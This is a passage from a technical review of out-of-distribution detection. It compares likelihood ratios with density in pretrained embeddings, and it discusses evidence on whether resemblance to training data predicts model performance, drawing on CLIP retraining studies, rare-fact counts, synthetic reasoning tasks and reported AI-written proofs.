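Zhang and Wischik argue that detectors should have used a ratio from the start. Like Li and colleagues, they distinguish OOD detection from the search for outliers. They accept a low p(x) as evidence of an outlier, but for OOD detection they recommend the likelihood ratio

LR(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x),

which is how many times more often inputs near x come up under the other distribution than under the training distribution. By a standard result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more OOD inputs at a given rate of false alarms. Ranking inputs by this ratio therefore gives the highest possible AUROC. It also gives the same ranking as the posterior probability that an input is OOD, whatever share of inputs that is.

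If p_out is uniform, ranking inputs by p(x) alone gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio p(x)/p_out(x), as Bitterwolf and colleagues showed for uniform noise. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) use this to defend density in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They suggest that it may always be possible to transform the space so that OOD inputs become uniformly distributed.

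In one dimension, replacing each input with its percentile among the OOD inputs makes the OOD inputs uniform. The density of the ID inputs in the new coordinates is then p_in(x)/p_out(x), so flagging inputs with low density is the same as flagging inputs with a high likelihood ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x). Choosing coordinates is therefore equivalent to choosing a reference distribution. But finding the right coordinates requires p_out, which a detector usually lacks.

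Researchers use various substitutes for p_out. One method Zhang and Wischik discuss uses a general-purpose compression program, because simple images tend to have high likelihoods and compress well. The generative model in the first experiment needs about 10,600 bits to describe a CIFAR-10 photograph and 7,300 for a house number. Suppose the compression program needs 15,000 bits for the photograph and 9,000 for the house number. Knowing the CIFAR-10 distribution then saves 4,400 bits on the photograph but only 1,700 on the house number, so the photograph now looks more in-distribution, as it should.

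The Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees the best result only for the true p_out, so a poor substitute can leave the detector no better off. Another method compares the model's likelihood with that of a second model, trained on altered pixels and meant to represent an image's background. Barkley and colleagues list its AUROC on SVHN as 0.064, lower than the 0.091 for the diffusion model's likelihood.

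The ratio also changes what "out-of-distribution" means. Once p_out is specified, the detector tests for inputs from that distribution, as under the source definition, and an input unlike either distribution can get almost any score. Zhang and Wischik leave open how to find a substitute for p_out that works for many kinds of OOD data.

### When a worse fit gives a better detector

Li and colleagues argue that improving a model of p(x) can make detection worse. They use the same two overlapping bell curves as before, N(0,1) for ID inputs and N(2,1) for OOD inputs, and model the ID inputs with a bell curve centred on a number μ. The best fit, μ = 0, ranks inputs by distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.86. Moving μ to −3 makes the model fit the training data badly, but larger inputs then almost always get lower densities, and the AUROC rises to 0.92. In theory, detection is best as μ approaches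 minus infinity, where the fit is worst.

The example shows that modeling p(x) accurately and detecting OOD inputs are different goals. But moving μ helps only if the OOD inputs are on the right. If we don't know where they are, the accurate model is still the safer choice.

Li and colleagues' experiment on ImageNet embeddings is harder to dismiss.

1. They fitted the Mahalanobis detector's model, one bell-shaped cloud for each class, to a ResNet-50's embeddings of ImageNet images. All the clouds had the same shape, which they estimated from the data.
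2. They gradually replaced the estimated shape with a plain sphere, which describes the embeddings less well.
3. At each step they measured how well the density separated ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD.

Detection improved steadily as the fit worsened. A related test used generative models of different sizes trained on photographs of faces. The models that assigned the lowest likelihoods to new faces were poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but beyond a certain point AUROC fell as the likelihoods improved.

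These results are evidence against using density to find new classes. They are weaker evidence against the density definition, under which an unfamiliar class such as the fur seals may be ID. Replacing the estimated shape with a sphere also changes the weight given to each direction in the embedding, and the new weights happened to suit ImageNet-OOD. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that a detector should model a coarser description of the input that keeps the differences the user cares about and ideally nothing else.

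### Density in pretrained embeddings

Most recent defenders of density measure it among the embeddings of a pretrained network instead of among raw pixels. Two photographs of a horse can be close together in embedding space even if few of their pixels match.

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tried this on street scenes. They fitted a density to the embeddings of the training images in Cityscapes, a collection of photographs for self-driving research, and tested whether the density was lower for scenes with unexpected objects or bad weather. Their best combination took embeddings from Grounding DINO, a model trained to find objects that match a text description, and estimated their density with a normalizing flow, a type of reversible network. The AUROC was 0.95 for real hazards on the road, 0.99 for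 objects that an image generator had added, and 1.00 for heavy artificial fog.

The results depended heavily on the embedding. The table shows the share of OOD scenes accepted as ID (FPR95) for different pretrained networks, using the same training images and type of density estimator.

| Network that supplied the embedding | Road hazards | Added objects | Light fog | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
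| Grounding DINO (SwinB) | 16% | 2% | 36% | 0% |
| CLIP (RN50x64) | 37% | 43% | 67% | 21% |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 59% | 65% | 52% | 9% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L/14) | 54% | 63% | 88% | 70% |

With Grounding DINO, every scene in heavy fog is OOD at this threshold, while with DINOv2 most are ID. Either answer could be right, depending on the use. A foggy street still contains cars and pedestrians, so an embedding that largely ignores fog may suit a user who cares only about objects. The same embedding would be dangerous if the car's other software was trained only in clear weather. CLIP was better than DINO at detecting objects but worse at detecting fog, so there is no single ranking of the embeddings.

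Järve and colleagues tested whether a better density estimator would help when the embedding stays fixed. They trained a diffusion model on embeddings from a small classifier, ResNet-18, instead of on pixels. The table compares the diffusion model's likelihood with a simple bell curve and with the best of the established detectors they tested, on OOD images that resemble the training data. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes.

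| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple bell curve | 0.692 | 0.709 |
| Diffusion model's likelihood | 0.873 | 0.522 |
| Best established detector | 0.906 | 0.837 |

On CIFAR-10, the more powerful estimator was much better than the bell curve and close to the best detector, but on ImageNet-200 it was barely better than guessing. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or not trained well enough for 200 classes. That is plausible, and it would mean that poor estimation caused the failure. It also suggests that density gets harder to estimate as data become more varied, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to estimate it for a web crawl.

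Barkley and colleagues instead kept the estimators fairly simple and improved the embeddings. They compared two detectors that use no class labels. The first fits one bell-shaped cloud to all the training embeddings and measures Mahalanobis distance from its centre. The second, ReSCOPED, tests typicality. It trains a small diffusion model on the embeddings to learn s, the direction and steepness with which log density rises at each point, and computes

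T = ‖s‖² / κ,

where κ measures how sharply the log density curves downwards. In the 100-dimensional example, T is r²/100, which is about 1 for ordinary samples and 0 at the origin. ReSCOPED flags inputs whose T is rare among the training data.

They used three sizes of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, with ImageNet-200 as ID and NINCO as OOD.

| Size of DINOv3 | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, ReSCOPED |
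|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.700 | 0.612 |
| Base | 0.800 | 0.838 |
| Large | 0.908 | 0.910 |

Both detectors improved greatly as the network grew, and the difference between them almost disappeared. The pattern was similar for 150 kinds of user request embedded with Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. As the models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, AUROC rose from 0.856 to 0.903 for Mahalanobis distance and to 0.900 for ReSCOPED. But on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.997 with the small network to 0.983 with the large one, which is still far better than any likelihood computed from pixels.

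These results answer the original failure, because a detector fitted to CIFAR-10 does place house numbers in a sparse region when it uses a strong embedding. They also weaken the case that density is too hard to estimate, since a single Gaussian did as well as a more elaborate method.

### Has the choice moved into the embedding?

Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies to embeddings as much as to pixels. They point out that even a representation containing only relevant, high-level information can be reversibly transformed in ways that change which inputs have higher density. Training produces one of many possible sets of coordinates, for reasons that usually have nothing to do with OOD detection.

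Li and colleagues searched for the directions in an embedding that best separated ImageNet from particular OOD images, though a real detector would not have those images in advance. Using only those directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector by more than 0.10 on average across four networks. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on iNaturalist's plants, and no single weighting of the embedding was best for all three.

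Larger networks reduce this problem but don't remove it. Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on embeddings of both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD to estimate the best result any detector could get from those embeddings. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, but that may be too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find differences that the simple one missed.

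Good embeddings might eventually converge, so that networks trained on different data by different methods all put the same inputs in sparse regions. The choice of embedding would then hardly matter, and the line would reflect something about the inputs themselves. The results from Barkley and colleagues are encouraging, but they show two detectors converging within one family of networks, not agreement across families. Equal AUROCs don't show agreement on individual images either, since two detectors that both score 0.91 on NINCO could be wrong about different photographs. The networks that Keser and colleagues tested clearly did not agree about fog.

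These experiments also measured the density of fairly small reference sets: Cityscapes, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200. Barkley and colleagues did not estimate how densely DINOv3's training images fill the space they helped to shape, so a photograph that is OOD for ImageNet-200 may still resemble many of those training images.

Embeddings have made density a practical tool, but they have not settled where to draw the line. Once a developer specifies the reference set, the embedding, the estimator and the threshold, anyone with access to all four can check whether an input is in-distribution. A different embedding may give a different answer, and the training data alone can't determine which to use. In the driving example, someone still has to decide whether fog should make an input out-of-distribution.

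## Does resemblance to the training data predict what a model can do?

A developer's choice of reference set, embedding and threshold determines which inputs count as in-distribution, but the distinction is useful only if a model performs differently on in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. Experiments on images, facts and reasoning tasks suggest that resemblance to the training data does predict how well a model performs, provided one compares the right features of the input with that data.

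### Removing the closest images

CLIP became known for its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and other test sets designed to be OOD for ImageNet classifiers, but these sets are not necessarily OOD for CLIP. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, and found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. Accuracy also rose with similarity to the training images. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had no similar training image, and up to 69% of those with a near-copy.

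To find out how much of CLIP's accuracy depends on such close matches, they removed them and trained the model again.

1. They removed duplicates and very similar images from LAION-400M, which left about 200 million, and added ImageNet's training images.
2. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, using a CLIP embedding to measure similarity.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one.
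4. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the remaining images.

The new training set was then no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet is. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained models.

| Images removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
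| Closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Closest to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Judging by ordinary ImageNet classifiers, a model with 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet should get only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP beat that by about 36 points before the closest images were removed from its training data and by about 31 points after, so those images explain only about 15% of its advantage. The correlation between similarity and accuracy had suggested a larger effect, possibly because sketches with close matches online tend to be conventional drawings, which are easy to recognize anyway.

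However, the removal took out sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, but left sketches of cats, chairs and most other things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed this out and said they had not measured how CLIP would do on a style it had never seen.

### Removing a whole style

They saw no clear rule for what counts as a sketch, so they had not tried to remove every one. A tattoo or a small drawing on a photographed object might count. A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) adopted a rule based on texture. An image is "natural" if it keeps fine-grained texture, as photographs do, and a "rendition" if its textures are flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. Images that mix the two are "ambiguous".

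LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition were made by separating photographs from drawings in a collection of 200 million LAION images. The classifiers that sorted the collection were trained on most of a set of 19,000 hand-labelled images, and their thresholds were set so that 98% of the images selected in a validation set were correct. This put about 57 million images in LAION-Natural and about 16 million in LAION-Rendition, leaving 64% of the collection in neither. Even with looser thresholds, a quarter of the images stayed ambiguous, so the line between photographs and drawings is unclear for a large share of the data in a web crawl.

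They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images and tested them on ImageNet-like collections from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training set | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

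Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images did not fall. LAION-Natural also lacks ambiguous images, which might have explained the drop, but adding renditions alone reversed it. Adding more natural images did not close the gap. Whether the training sets had 4 million images or 57 million, the model trained on natural images had only about 40% of the other model's accuracy on most sets of renditions.

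Photographs helped a little. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. The 17.8% figure may be slightly too high as a measure of performance on an unseen style, because a 2% sorting error would leave about a million misclassified images in LAION-Natural.

### Near neighbours and wider neighbourhoods

The two sets of measurements are compatible, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe the later result as a direct challenge to the earlier conclusion. They applied the new classifiers to the 2023 training set from which the images closest to all six test sets had been removed. At least 6.4% of the remaining images, or at least 11 million, were renditions (drawings, paintings and graphics). The first experiment had removed images very similar to each test sketch but left many other renditions in the training data, whereas the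 second removed most renditions.

The size of the neighbourhood therefore matters for the density definition. A detector based only on near-copies would have labelled many sketches OOD for the 2023 model, which nevertheless classified 44.8% of them correctly. A detector based on images in the same style would have labelled them ID for that model and OOD for one trained on LAION-Natural, which matches the two models' accuracy much better. A broader removal in the 2023 work fits the same pattern. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted 50 to 150 million images, starting with the closest, accuracy fell much faster than when they deleted the same number at random.

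The accuracy that remained in the first experiment could come from CLIP combining what it learned from sketches of other things with what it learned from photographs of dogs. Neither experiment tests this directly, but *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of concepts appear together in LAION-400M's captions, using pointwise mutual information to correct for how common each concept is on its own. CLIP's accuracy on images containing a pair correlated strongly with this measure, which suggests that CLIP can combine familiar concepts, but less well when they rarely appear together in the training data.

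### Counting concepts

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) measures resemblance by counting. It takes 4,029 concepts from 27 test tasks and counts how many items in five open image collections contain each one. An item counts only if its caption names the concept and an image-tagging program finds it in the picture. The paper then compares these counts with the performance of 34 models, including ten versions of CLIP.

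For CLIP, accuracy rose in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b·log₁₀(number of images).

Suppose b, the gain from each tenfold increase in images, is 10 percentage points. Going from 100 images of a concept to 1,000 then adds 10 points, but the next 10 points require 9,000 more images, and the 10 after that require 90,000 more. The relationship has no sudden jump, so there is no number of images at which a concept passes from OOD to ID.

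Models might do better on common concepts only because the training data contains more near-copies of those concepts' test images. To check, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million LAION images most similar to the test sets and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell substantially overall, but it still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency. It also rose this way in models trained on 30 million artificial images with a different mix of concepts.

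The "Let It Wag!" test covers 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models tried on it did worse than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for better models. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because a wormsnake is hard to tell from other small snakes even after seeing many pictures.

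The same concepts tended to be rare in every collection. Correlations between the concept counts of the four collections used to train the CLIP models ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, even though one had 3 million images and another had 400 million. An open crawl therefore roughly indicates which concepts are rare in a crawl that a developer keeps secret, and adding another crawl mostly gives a model more of what it has already seen.

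### Rare facts

Text makes it easier to address the worry that rare things are simply harder. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted how many training documents were relevant to each of thousands of factual questions. For a question about Dante's birthplace, the relevant documents were those that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

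The count of relevant documents is crude, since only a third of a sample of 300 contained enough information to answer the question. But two checks suggest that the number of relevant documents caused the differences in accuracy. People who could read the source text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions were not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, but changed little on those that had had few, because the first model had already got most of them wrong.

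It also mattered what they counted. Among facts whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned one of the names, such as Dante or Florence, no longer predicted accuracy. This is a problem for definitions of rarity that count how often the subject appears instead of the fact. *RPDR* (2026), which presents a method for finding documents that answer rare questions, calls a question "long-tail" if the frequency of its subject is at or below a threshold. By that rule, a question about an obscure detail of Dante's life is not long-tail, because Dante is famous.

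All this evidence comes from an early generation of models. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that matching human accuracy on rare facts would take more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters, assuming that future models resembled BLOOM in everything but size. *RPDR* says that large models still struggle with rare facts and confuse them with popular ones, but the work it cites for this dates from 2023 and 2024. Average scores don't help much in judging how far models have improved on rare facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) argues that existing evaluation practices obscure how models behave in the tail.

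Frequency is also no longer a good predictor of accuracy once a model can look things up. When Kandpal and colleagues gave language models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, the models no longer did worse on rare facts. If anything, they did slightly better on them, as people had. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that adjusting a model's parameters cannot supply a fact missing from both the training data and the data used for the adjustment, such as yesterday's news, but a search engine can. They concede that their formal statement of this is true by construction. For a model with search, whether the search finds the right page may matter more than frequency. Rarity still has some effect on that, since the simple search program Kandpal and colleagues tried was somewhat worse at finding passages about rare facts.

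### Models with open training data

The training data for the OLMo-2 language models is public, so researchers can compare the models' behaviour with the text they were trained on. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested which verb tense two OLMo-2 models associate with a given year. It compared their predictions with those of two simple models built from word counts in the same training data, one based on short sequences of words and the other on words that appear in the same sentence. The OLMo-2 predictions were closer to those of the count-based models than to a random baseline, which is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that this behaviour follows the training distribution.

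*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examined questions that compare two things, such as the areas of two countries or the birth years of two people. Early in training, the model's answers track how often the names appear in the training data. The first public version of the smallest OLMo-2 had already been trained on about 3 billion tokens, so the researchers retrained the model from scratch to observe earlier steps. In seven of the nine tasks, this pattern always appeared within the first 200 training steps and persisted to the end of the 1,000-step run.

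A rule like this can give correct answers for the wrong reason. Large countries probably get more mentions than small ones, so the rule would often pick the larger country, but it would fail on a small country that people write about constantly. The model would be wrong in that case because the small country is the more familiar input, as measured by density. This describes a model at the start of training, not a finished one, but it shows that dense training data don't guarantee a sound method.

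### Reasoning in a controlled world

Recall is the ability we would most expect to depend on how often something appears in the training data. *CoLoTa* (2025) notes that earlier work on rare knowledge focused on factual recall, and introduces a test of commonsense reasoning about obscure people and things. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, went further and built an artificial environment to control exactly what a model was trained on.

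Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch to transform short strings of letters using two basic operations. A letter shift moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning ABCD into NOPQ. A position shift moves the first letter to the end, turning ABCD into BCDA. Each task applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate result before the answer. The researchers trained the models on some combinations of operations and tested them on others. In the table, L is a letter shift and P is a position shift.

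| Trained on | Tested on | Steps and answer all correct |
|---|---|---|
| LL | LL | 100% |
| LL, LP, PL | PP | 0.01% |
| LL | LP | 0% |
| LL | PP | 0% |

The second row is the most surprising, because the model had been trained on P as both a first and a second operation, though never twice in a row. It always wrote the intermediate steps correctly, then almost always gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues explain this as imitation of the most similar task in training. The opposite error appeared in a test with L and P, which give the same result in either order. A model trained on one order and tested on the other always wrote the wrong steps but gave the correct answer. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to return to four.

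Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning depends on how far the test data differ from the training data. They support this with a theorem, which says that with high probability

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows,

where B is the largest possible loss on one example. Δ is the total variation distance, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

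The theorem limits how badly a model can do near its training data, but it does not imply that the model will do badly far from that data. If B is 1, the limit becomes meaningless once Δ reaches one half, because no error can exceed 1. Δ is large for almost any specialized test. By the looser estimate, about 14% of LAION images are renditions, while a test set of sketches consists entirely of renditions, so Δ is at least 0.86 even though LAION has around 28 million renditions to learn from.

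Their follow-up experiment shows the same weakness in the measure. When they added examples of the unseen task to the fine-tuning data, a share of about 0.015% was enough for the models to learn it quickly. Yet adding that share reduces Δ, the distance between the distributions, only from 1 to 0.99985. As with rare images, it seems better to count relevant examples than to measure their share of the data.

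Zhao and colleagues saw similar patterns of failure when they fine-tuned two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the same kind of data. But the tasks may be too simple to reveal much about models trained on the web. Training on three of the four possible pairs does little to make a model learn the general rule "apply whichever operations the prompt names", whereas web text contains a huge variety of procedures combined in different ways. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial setting may not capture the richness of natural language, and that they can't measure how far a question is from the secret training data of a commercial model.

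### Proofs that no training set contained

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the problem, which concerns two quantities calculated from an n-by-n table of numbers. The determinant can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a polynomial in n. The permanent has the same formula with the minus signs changed to plus signs, but the proofs establish that computing it takes more than any polynomial number of operations. The number is at least n raised to a power that grows like (log n)^(1/3) in Anthropic's proof and like (log n)^(1/4) in OpenAI's.

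The conjecture had been open since the late 1970s, so no training set contained a proof. A system that could only reproduce items from its training data could not have written one, so a model's abilities are not limited to what its training set contains. The result also counts against a strong interpretation of Zhao and colleagues' experiment, that models can't go beyond the combinations they were trained on.

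The proof doesn't rule out the density definition, because the definitions compared so far classify inputs, and the input here was ordinary. Researchers have written about this famous conjecture for decades, so a request for a proof falls in a well-covered region of the training data. The output was new, but it isn't fully separate from the input, because a language model writes a proof piece by piece and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. After a few pages, the model is working from definitions and intermediate results that no training document contains.

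Whether such a text is far from the training data depends on the unit measured. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, and each has a probability of one half under the training distribution, given the steps before it. The whole proof then has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, which is below any reasonable threshold, but a detector that examined one step at a time would flag none of them. A proof can therefore be new as a whole and still consist of steps that the training data cover well.

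The evidence on how new the methods were is mixed. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, cites the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur as saying that the advance goes far beyond earlier mathematical techniques. This seems inconsistent with the idea that the model only rearranged well-known methods. The report also says that the two companies' proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. Some overlap would be expected if both systems drew on the same literature, though two good mathematicians might also arrive at the same idea because it works.

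In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes first impressions from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years. She wrote that the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code", unlike the standard constructions in the field, but also cites a great deal of previous work. She found many of the citations irrelevant, so they are weak evidence that the ideas came from those papers.

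Mathematics may also be a favourable case for going beyond the training data, because people and programs can check the results. Wang and colleagues argue that systems which check their outputs and try again can handle inputs that a model alone would get wrong. Suppose a model finds the right next step in only one attempt out of 100 because the problem is unfamiliar. If a checker can recognize the right step, at least one of 500 independent attempts will succeed more than 99% of the time. A proof checker works equally well however unusual the argument is. There is no similar checker for the birthplace of an obscure poet, where a wrong answer looks just like a right one unless someone finds a document. The same distance from the training data could be a much greater obstacle for facts than for proofs.

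Explaining the proofs by density still requires a way to measure it, because someone looking back can always find familiar ingredients in a success or an unusual feature in a failure. Kandpal and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding what to count before they looked at accuracy. For a similar test in mathematics, researchers could choose open problems that experts consider about equally hard, count the papers that use the methods each problem seems to need, and predict which ones AI will solve first. If AI solved the problems with little relevant literature just as early as the others, density would be a poor explanation.
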